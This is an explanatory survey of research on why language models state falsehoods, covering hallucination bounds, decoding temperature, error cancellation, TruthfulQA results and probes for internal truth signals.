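The proof assumes that the training documents are independent samples, contain no false statements and each include at most one arbitrary fact. It also assumes that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and equally likely to appear in new text. The bound doesn't apply to systematic facts such as sums, which a model can work out from a rule.

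The term containing 300 is negligible for claims about who ate what, where and why, because the false combinations vastly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays, though, the term is 300/364, or 0.82. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing.

### Generating and checking

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to questions and answers and gives a much tighter bound for birthdays. The paper relates generating statements to the seemingly easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid, which it calls "Is-It-Valid".

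Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are drawn at random from E, the set of plausible errors. A base model can take the test if we count it as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Let err_iiv be the share of items it gets wrong, and err the probability that it produces an error when it generates text. Then

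$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

V is the set of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the frequency of those statements in real text.

The proof covers both kinds of mistake on the test. The model accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts is no larger than its probability of generating them.

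If the model instead rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of real text, it must assign a tenth of its probability, to within δ, to the statements it rejects. The valid ones can take up at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half the test.

In the birthday example, assume that the model gets every test item right about people in its training text. The other 20 percent of questions are about people who aren't in that text. Right and wrong dates for them look alike to the model, so it gets half of those test items wrong. err_iiv is therefore 10 percent, which doubles to 20 percent. In the theorem's version for questions, the middle term is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of possible errors. Here that is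 2/364 (the right date and "I don't know" both count as valid), or about half a percentage point. The model must therefore answer falsely at least about 19.5 percent of the time, less δ.

As a rule of thumb, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. Their exact bound for N training examples also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. With perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0 percent for 100 million examples, but only 7.7 percent for one million. They also describe a method that produces a calibrated model with an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

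This bound would apply even to a model that memorised all 20 million singleton birthdays, because the unavoidable errors concern people who don't appear in the text at all. The singletons only indicate how often such people will come up. Real models also forget many facts they have seen once, as the experiment with passages inserted into OLMo's training suggests, so their error rates may be well above the minimum.

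The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it accepts, rescaling those probabilities would lower its prediction loss, and training adjusts the model to reduce that loss. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

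Both proofs assume error-free training text, so false text and missing text are separate causes of false answers. If an obituary misprints a birthday, a model may repeat the mistake, and correcting the obituary could prevent that. But a model that has learned to supply a date will also make one up for someone who never had an obituary, and then there is no text to correct. Kalai and colleagues expect base models trained on real text, which contains errors, to do even worse than the bounds require.

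### Objections to the bounds

Kalai and colleagues agree that a model can avoid error by answering "I don't know". They give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says it doesn't know. But they argue that such a program isn't a good model of human text. People who write about birthdays mostly give dates, so a model that usually declined would have a large δ and a high prediction loss. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable for well-calibrated base models but not for language models in general.

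This reply depends on how rarely people write that they don't know something. Suppose the corpus also contained 100 million admissions of not knowing someone's birthday, spread over the same people in the same proportions. The singleton rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent, because its definition counts those statements in the total but not as singletons. A model that matched this text would decline to answer half the time and make half as many errors.

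Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer more often, though it can also make the model somewhat less calibrated, and it doesn't always succeed. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute this partly to grading that rewards guessing.

The bounds on error don't depend on next-word prediction, though others blame it for models' errors. They argue that a model that has begun "Adam Kalai was born on" can't finish the sentence honestly if it doesn't know the date. This may add to the errors of real models, but the proofs use only the probability that a model gives to a whole document. A model that produced entire documents at once would face the same minimum error rate if it fitted the text equally well.

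The assumptions about unseen facts are more open to question. *Innovation* (2026) shows that Kalai and Vempala's bound depends heavily on assuming that unseen statements are equally likely to appear in future text. Without this assumption, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala had already given a weaker result of this kind, which is useful only if false statements outnumber true ones by much more than the number of training documents. They also accept that real facts often have patterns. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model could learn the habit and guess correctly. *Innovation* derives other lower bounds that complement theirs, so this weakness doesn't make the general conclusion false, but it makes the exact rate less certain outside the idealised setting.

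The bounds also leave many hallucinations unexplained. Academic papers usually appear in several places, including indexes and their authors' web pages, so few of them are singletons. Kalai and Vempala say there is therefore no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models have often done so anyway, perhaps because they have too little capacity to store every real reference. In May 2025, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title and the wrong year for Adam Kalai's dissertation.

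Finally, the predicted rate assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues say that error rates may be even higher when they don't. That seems right for someone researching obscure ancestors, but a user who asks only about film stars should get a wrong birthday far less often than one time in five.

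## When errors in the text cancel and when they are learned

Real text contains errors, unlike the text in the hallucination proofs. Step 4 of the argument allows for errors only if they are few or cancel out. Whether they cancel in a language model depends on how they are distributed and how software picks an answer from the model's probabilities.

### Training preserves the disagreement

As the example of "Paris" and "a" showed, the prediction loss is lowest when a model reproduces the proportions in its training text. The same is true of competing answers to a question. If answer i makes up a share p_i of the answers in the text, and a model gives it the probability q_i, the average loss is

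$$L(q) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i + \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second is zero when every q_i equals p_i and positive otherwise.

Suppose that, among texts that say how much of their brains people use, 55 percent give the true answer and 45 percent repeat the myth that people use only ten percent. If a model gave the true answer a probability of 90 percent, further training on these texts would push that probability back towards 55 percent.

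Errors do not cancel at this stage, however they are spread. If software draws answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, the model is right as often as the texts are. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence*. They consider several experts who each answer an equal share of every kind of question. A model that minimises the loss on their answers learns the average of their probabilities, which can't score higher than the best expert.

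### How decoding changes the proportions

Software rarely uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely answer, and in the limit of T = 0, known as greedy decoding, the software always picks it. The table shows how often a model that matches its training text would give the true answer in three cases.

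| Answers in the text | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 55%, one myth 45% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| Truth 45%, one myth 55% | 45% | 40% | 27% | 0% |
| Truth 40%, twelve different errors at 5% each | 40% | 84% | over 99.9% | 100% |

At T = 0.5 the formula squares each share. With twelve scattered errors, the truth gets 0.40² = 0.16 and each error gets 0.05² = 0.0025. The errors total 0.03, so the truth has 0.16 out of 0.19, or 84 percent. With a single myth at 55 percent, squaring gives the truth 0.2025 out of 0.505, or 40 percent, down from 45 percent in the text.

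At low temperatures, the model gives the true answer most often in the case where the largest share of the text is false. This is possible because the result depends on whether the truth is more common than the most common single error. When errors scatter, greedy decoding can therefore produce the true answer even if the text is not "mostly true", the condition in step 4. When there is only one rival answer, a small majority for the myth is enough to make the model wrong every time.

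The table treats each answer as a single unit, but people can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose the 55 percent of texts that are right consist of 30 percent that say "nearly all of it" and 25 percent that say "one hundred percent", while the other 45 percent all say "ten percent". Greedy decoding now gives the myth, although most of the texts are right. This could put true answers at a disadvantage, because a popular myth often circulates as a slogan with fixed wording. Software also applies the temperature to one token at a time, so the first word chosen can determine the answer.

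### Playing better than the players

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of temperature with chess, where ratings let researchers compare a model with the people it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on records of human games, drawn from a collection of about a billion on the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character of each record and never received the rules or a picture of the board. Three models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively.

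Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks the move it rates most likely, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither outperformed the players it was trained on, as the proof predicts.

Weak players often make reasonable moves until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. A low temperature removes rare moves and keeps common ones, so it works roughly like a majority vote. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning, as Stockfish estimated it, from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose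 from 22.6 to 29.6 percent.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make fewer mistakes that other players' better moves would outweigh, so a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with random errors. In positions that came up more than 100 times, the stronger groups' moves were less varied. That fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly, and it leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. There the model has no recorded moves to count, so it must be generalising from similar positions.

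A model can beat its sources in this way only if the software uses a low temperature and the most common answer is better than the best single source's. The second condition usually requires sources that make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also say that their result shows a model removing errors and is no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's.

### A vote on facts

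Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They kept the structure of a set of Wikidata facts but replaced the names with fictional ones, so that GPT-2 could not already have learned the answers. They then simulated experts who each had some facts right and the rest corrupted. The corruptions were plausible, such as one country replacing another, and each expert's errors were independent of the others'.

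A model trained on text by 100 experts, each of whom was right about only 20 percent of the facts, answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the experts. So errors can cancel even when four in five statements in the corpus are false, provided that the writers make their errors independently.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and they describe another way for a model to do better than its sources. A neurologist writes more about the brain than a tax lawyer does. If people write mostly about what they understand, the truth gets a larger share of the text on each subject than it would in a poll of everyone. With two experts, a and b, the model can beat both of them only if

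$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

Here r is how well an expert answers a given question, and g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. The condition is that, on average, people who write more about a question also answer it better. Self-help authors who write at length about the brain but answer questions about it badly make this condition less likely to hold, and the loss does not correct for them.

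Independent errors are also less common than the simulation assumes. When ten websites copy a wrong date from an eleventh, the corpus contains the same error eleven times. Errors that aren't copied can also coincide. In nearly a quarter of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected from Wikipedia, the two numbers differed by one unit, so wrong answers seem to cluster near the right one.

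Errors also cancel more reliably when more writers mention a fact. Suppose that each writer has a 70 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. With three writers, the right answer has a majority about 78 percent of the time, and with eleven, about 92 percent. If only one writer mentions the fact, the chance stays at 70 percent at any sampling temperature. Errors are therefore least likely to cancel for rare facts, which are also the hardest for models to store.

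### Questions that people get wrong together

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* from questions they expected models to answer with popular errors. They introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123 doesn't qualify, because few people have written it down and a better model of the text would get the product right. But better prediction could make a model more likely to say "seven years of bad luck" when asked what happens if you smash a mirror.

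The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and removed those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. Any answer that asserts nothing false counts as truthful, including "No comment".

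All the models answered with greedy decoding. The largest GPT-3 model did best, giving truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions when its prompt encouraged it to be careful. A person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question scored 94 percent. With the standard prompt, larger GPT-3 models gave fewer truthful answers than smaller ones. The last column below shows the share of informative answers that were true.

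| GPT-3 size (weights) | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful among informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 19.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

The fall in the first column became the paper's best-known finding, but much of it comes from small models giving true answers that don't address the question. For example, the smallest model's answer to the mirror question was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. About a fifth of informative answers were truthful at every model size. The careful prompt had a similar effect on the largest model. It nearly tripled the share of truthful answers, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2 to 21.4 percent.

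A multiple-choice version gives better evidence that the larger models had learned the myths. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to a fixed set of true and false answers, so a model could not score well by producing something irrelevant. Most models scored below chance, and larger ones did worse. Ignorance alone should produce scores near chance, so a score well below it suggests that a model has learned to favour the false answers.

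Filtering the questions against GPT-3 could have artificially produced the decline in truthfulness with size, so Lin and colleagues checked for this. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models that weren't used for the filtering, showed a similar decline. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions didn't cause the decline. On the 380 unfiltered questions, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.378 at the smallest size to 0.284 at the largest, although the 6.7-billion-weight model scored lower still, at 0.258.

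The TruthfulQA results show that a model can fit its training text better without becoming more truthful. They do not measure how often models repeat myths in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues chose the questions for their difficulty. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the TruthfulQA decline as "unwanted imitation".

### What became of the trend

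Lin and colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would help much, and early results from other models partly supported them. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and DeepMind's Gopher, improved with size at the largest scales, but slowly. A straight line through the scores of OpenAI's InstructGPT reaches only 48 percent at 10²⁰ weights, though Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice. Anthropic's model improved with size only after extra training to behave as if its prompt asked for honest answers. Without that training, its scores fell as it grew, as GPT-3's had.

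DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was smaller than Gopher but trained on more text, scored 43.6 percent on the multiple-choice version, compared with Gopher's 29.5 percent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concludes that better modelling of the pretraining data can by itself substantially improve truthfulness. That conflicts with a simple reading of the mixture arithmetic, in which a better model only matches the myths more closely. One possible reason is that the proportions differ between kinds of document, and a better model can use more of the context to tell which apply.

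By January 2025 the decline had ended even for base models, according to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a post by the benchmark's creators. They were less sure that it had ended for models that write their own answers without examples in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, probably came close to human performance. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement. The creators also note that developers may have used TruthfulQA, or similar questions, as a target in post-training. A high score today is therefore weak evidence about what next-word prediction teaches.

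*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could in theory answer 79.6 percent of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions correctly from the answer options alone. For example, several wrong options often paraphrase one another, so a test-taker can do well by choosing the odd one out. TruthfulQA's creators replaced the options with one true and one false answer, and nearly all models scored higher on the new version. They concluded that the extra options probably hadn't been helping the models. The higher scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because guessing is right half the time with two options and no more than a fifth of the time with five or six.

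The new version has its own weakness, because the form of an answer can hint at whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and whether the answer begins with a negation. The classifier never saw the questions, yet it picked out the true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, according to the project page, where chance is 50 percent. A quarter of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. Removing the most revealing answer pairs left 476 of 790 and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2 percent. The ranking of 14 open models stayed nearly the same.

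These criticisms weaken recent scores more than they weaken the 2021 finding. In the original test, models wrote their own answers. Even in the original multiple-choice version, the researchers computed the probability of each answer separately, so a model never received the options together and couldn't pick the odd one out.

### Random errors and consistent ones

TruthfulQA can't show why some errors survive training and others don't, because nobody controlled how often each myth appeared in the corpus. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, fixed the frequencies and varied only the pattern of the errors. The paper is a single-author preprint that uses small models and mostly mathematics, so its results are suggestive at best for large models trained on the web.

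Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In the version with random errors, the wrong solution might contain an arbitrary slip and end in 2x + 11. In the version with consistent errors, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type followed the same false rule. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the wrong solution to this example ends in 2x + 5.

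To measure a preference for the right answer, Krestnikov listed every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced for a problem, about twelve on average, and calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The correct answer and one wrong answer each appear once, and the other wrong answers never appear. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct answer a 50 percent share. The table lists this share and two measures that compare the correct answer with only one wrong answer.

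| Model size (weights) | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Random errors: pairs won | Consistent rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With 86 million weights, the model assigned the right answer 59.0 percent of the probability against random errors, and 59.4 percent on a second corpus with a different error generator. This preference is modest, but larger than the proportions in the text would produce. Against a consistent false rule, the model showed no preference for the right answer at any size. The shares slightly below 50 percent arose mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher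 probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share at 86 million weights was 49.3 percent.

The low shares for the smaller models don't mean that they preferred wrong answers, because small models also give some probability to answers they never saw. In a related test, Krestnikov trained models on text with no false rule, where the share should have been 100 percent. The largest model reached 99.7 percent, but the smallest reached only 64.1 percent. On the second corpus, which repeated problems more often, the preference for correct answers appeared in models with 12 million weights or more.

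### Why comparing pairs overstated the effect

Researchers usually test such preferences by comparing a correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the correct one gets the higher probability. A model that merely copies the proportions in its text can pass this test without any preference for the truth. In the earlier example with twelve scattered errors, it gives the correct answer 40 percent of the probability and each error 5 percent, so the correct answer gets the higher probability in all twelve comparisons. Dividing the same wrong answers into more forms makes the test easier to pass, because each form gets a smaller share of the probability.

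At 86 million weights, the share against all possible errors was 9 percentage points above the no-preference level. The share against the single error in the text was 27.6 points above it, and the percentage of pairs won was 37.4 points above it. Comparing single answers therefore overstated the effect by a factor of three to four. In smaller models on the main corpus, comparing single answers indicated a strong preference where the share against all possible errors showed none.

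Greedy decoding benefits from the same splitting. Krestnikov had the 86-million-weight models solve new problems and checked their answers with a mathematics program. The model trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent, and the one trained with a consistent rule solved 35.5 percent. This difference in accuracy is real for a user, but some of it may come only from probability being split among different wrong answers.

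### Compression as an explanation

Krestnikov originally proposed that training favours truth because truth is easier to compress. A program can use a model's predictions to compress a text, and the total loss in bits is roughly the length of the compressed version. A correct rule covers thousands of solutions, while each random error needs separate storage. A consistent false rule is as compact as a correct one, so training would not favour the correct one. This account fits the main results, but it also predicts that a model should give a false rule less probability relative to the truth as the false rule becomes more complicated. Krestnikov tested that prediction in two ways.

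The first test increased the number of false rules and assigned one at random to each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the percentage of pairs won from 47.0 to 79.1, which the first version of the paper treated as its main evidence for compression. But the share against all possible errors barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, and fell to 38.7 percent with ten rules. The pairs became easier to win only because the wrong answers came in more forms.

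The second test used a single false rule, which took a number from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries and added it to a product. A longer table makes the rule harder to compress. In models with 86 million weights, the share against the one error in the text rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent as the table grew, while the share against all the errors the table could produce fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that these experiments had measured compression, and now describes compression as the motivation for the research.

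The 55.6 percent for the one-entry table is an exception to the main finding, because that rule is also consistent, yet some probability went to the truth instead. The rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

A later experiment suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct answer's share was 54.5 to 56.8 percent when the errors were random. It fell to 43.1 to 44.7 percent when a digit visible in the problem determined which error appeared, a pattern the model could learn. The correct answer was still more probable than the error indicated by the digit, with 65.1 percent of their combined probability in the 474-million-weight model. The lower share may therefore reflect less confidence in the right answer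 rather than a preference for the wrong one.

Models also learned consistent errors from ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by fixed substitutions such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". The models preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs. Comparing pairs is fair here because each original has just one false version.

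When false answers follow a rule, their frequency strongly affects whether models prefer them. When 60 percent of the solutions in the mathematical corpus followed a false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72 percent of pairs. When 80 percent did, the models preferred it in 90 percent of pairs. A myth that most writers repeat in the same form is similar to such a rule. Step 4 can therefore rely on cancellation for scattered slips about well-covered facts, but not for shared misconceptions.

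## Whether models tell true text from false

Errors don't cancel when a shared misconception is the most common answer in the text. But the rest of a document can show how reliable its writer is. If people who repeat one myth usually repeat others, a model that recognises the first myth in a document can lower its prediction loss on the rest. A good predictor of human text would then have to distinguish true statements from false ones, although nobody has labelled them. This is the best defence of step 4, because it doesn't require the text to be mostly true.

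### Do false statements cluster?

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) is that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

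Annotators judged whether each event mentioned in 2,913 news articles had happened. Among the 71,274 mentions whose verdict was certain, 2.09 percent were false. If false mentions fell at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice as high, so false mentions clustered within articles.

This is weak support for the hypothesis. These labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a true sentence such as "the minister did not resign" can be labelled false. The clustering may therefore show mainly that some articles discuss several things that did not happen. It is also slight. When one mention in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from 2.1 to about 4.3 percent. False claims may cluster much more on a conspiracy website, but the news figures can't show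 that.

### How many bits the truth is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues also calculate what a model could gain in an idealised corpus. Each document gives a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a fraction r of the documents, both attributes are correct. In the others, a program draws both at random from a list of A attributes.

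Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores whether the document is truthful. The best it can do for the second attribute is to give the correct one a probability of r + (1 − r)/A, and each of the others (1 − r)/A. A model that knows which kind of document it has can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in truthful documents, and every attribute 1/A in the rest. When A is large, the average losses on the second attribute are

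$$L_{\text{ignores}} \approx H(r) + (1-r)\log_2 A, \qquad L_{\text{knows}} = (1-r)\log_2 A$$

so that knowing whether the document is truthful saves

$$H(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

The saving is 1 bit when half the documents are truthful and about 0.14 bits when 98 percent are. The second figure is an average. The model saves only 0.03 bits in a truthful document, because it already gave the correct answer a high probability, and 5.6 bits in an untruthful one, because it stops giving that answer a high probability. About 80 percent of the total gain therefore comes from predicting false text better.

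In this corpus, a document's two attributes are either both truthful or both random. The link is much weaker in the news articles. On those figures, knowing whether one mention is false would save an average of about 0.0003 bits in predicting whether another is false. A long document contains many such clues, so the total saving could still matter over trillions of tokens, but nobody has measured it for web text.

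### A one-layer model that learns the difference

To test whether a model would learn to make this saving, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward sublayers. The training data covered 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99 percent of the documents were truthful. Training went through two phases.

1. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorised the correct attributes. It then predicted the correct second attribute with a probability near 1, even when the first attribute was wrong.
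2. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million documents, a linear probe could suddenly tell from the model's vectors whether a document was truthful. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct second attribute a lower probability after a wrong first one.

The order makes sense, because a model can't detect that "France, Rome" is wrong until it has learned "France, Paris".

A simplified version of the model shows how the detection works. Attention combines the vectors for a subject x and an attribute y. Leaving out some coefficients, the result contains

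$$v = \big[g(x) - y\big] + \big[g^{-1}(y) - x\big]$$

Here g(x) is the attribute the model has stored for the subject, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject it has stored for the attribute. For "France, Paris", both brackets are zero. For "France, Rome", they are "Paris minus Rome" and "Italy minus France". The model then rescales the whole vector to a standard length, a routine step in transformers called layer normalisation. Rescaling strengthens the prediction of the next attribute when the brackets are zero, and the prediction ends up weaker when they are large. In this model, true and false documents become linearly separable only after the rescaling.

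The signal still appeared when 99.9 percent of the documents were truthful, though it took longer. It did not appear when all of them were truthful, because it could not then improve the model's predictions.

In this experiment, however, "correct" means "most frequent". If most documents gave Rome as the capital of France, the same mechanism would treat "Paris" as a sign of an unreliable document. The false attributes were also random, so the experiment covers scattered errors but not errors that follow a consistent rule.

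### Signs of it in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about the languages that people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct language in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower than after true ones. A linear classifier applied to the model's internal vectors separated true sentences from false ones with more than 95 percent accuracy in the middle and last layers. The researchers calculated the difference between the average vectors for true and false sentences and added it to the model's vectors while the model ran. This tended to make the correct language more likely, even after false sentences.

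They also tested versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in its pretraining. Each prompt contained four statements. The first three were either all true or all false, and the probe had to tell which. Its score, AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model was about the final word after false statements than after true ones.

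| Training step | Final words predicted correctly | Probe AUC | Added uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The two phases overlapped in this model, because the probe improved while the model was still learning facts. There was also no evidence that layer normalisation produced the separation. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore present their mechanism as one possible way a truth signal could arise, and large models may well have others.

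### Reliable and unreliable writers

A model could also detect unreliable text from its style, without checking its claims. Joshi, Rando and colleagues suggest in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models learn types of writer, or personas. The BBC and the New York Times write in similar ways and agree on many facts, so a model could group them and predict that a new document in the same style is also reliable.

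Joshi and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could predict if Alpaca, an early assistant model, would answer TruthfulQA questions truthfully. The probe used the model's vectors at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. It reached an F1 score of about 65 percent, which was better than guessing. The researchers think the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. Topic alone doesn't explain the result, because the probe beat guessing within five of the six largest categories.

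They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others. The questions were about unrelated facts, so the training couldn't have taught the model the answers to the test questions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers on this test and on a second set of 83 questions about misconceptions.

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Second set, human judges |
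|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |

The improvement on TruthfulQA is large, but some of it may come from habits that suit the test, such as answering "no," which is often correct there. On the second set, the gain was only 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each score. Training on false answers had a clearer effect on both sets. The results are therefore stronger evidence that training can make a model generally untruthful than that it can make one generally truthful.

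In a further experiment, Joshi and colleagues invented arithmetic symbols, each with one true and one false meaning, and trained small transformers on equations by simulated writers. In one corpus, some writers used the true meaning of nearly every symbol and others used the false meaning. A model trained on this corpus extended each writer's habit to a symbol it had never seen that writer use. In another corpus, every writer was truthful about some symbols and untruthful about others, with little overlap. A model trained on that corpus did not generalise consistently, and it gave false answers for the most truthful of the new writers.

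Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the first model's last layer before it output one. For the most truthful writer, they recovered the true answer 100 percent of the time and the false one 79 percent. For the least truthful, the figures were 93 and 96 percent. Probes for an unrelated answer succeeded only 24 to 48 percent of the time. The model apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fitted the writer. If large models do the same, they may repeat a myth when a question reads like the start of a conspiracy forum thread, even when they have also computed the right answer.

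### Learning which sources to trust

A model might also learn more from sources that have been reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, using six questions about each of 4,000 famous people.

In the first stage, the model trained on questions and answers about people whose names had been replaced with random strings, and on separate definitions of those strings. For example, a definition might state that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and an answer that xyz was a queen. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new strings, some with each tag, but no questions about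 them. It then answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, and it was greater in larger models.

When the tags were right only 95 percent of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on whether a definition fitted the answers. It absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more readily than right ones with the unreliable tag. Learning to trust a source in this way can therefore make its mistakes more influential. On a direct question about who a string stood for, the model did better with a tag it had never encountered than with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained. The model may have learned to distrust the bad source more than to trust the good one.

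Web documents have no such tags. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in language models, points out that this leaves models with mainly superficial stylistic cues. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), models trained on conflicting facts tended to learn the version written like a newspaper or a scientific report. The paper hypothesizes that such text agrees more often with the rest of the training data. If so, the preference would not protect models against a myth that newspapers repeat.

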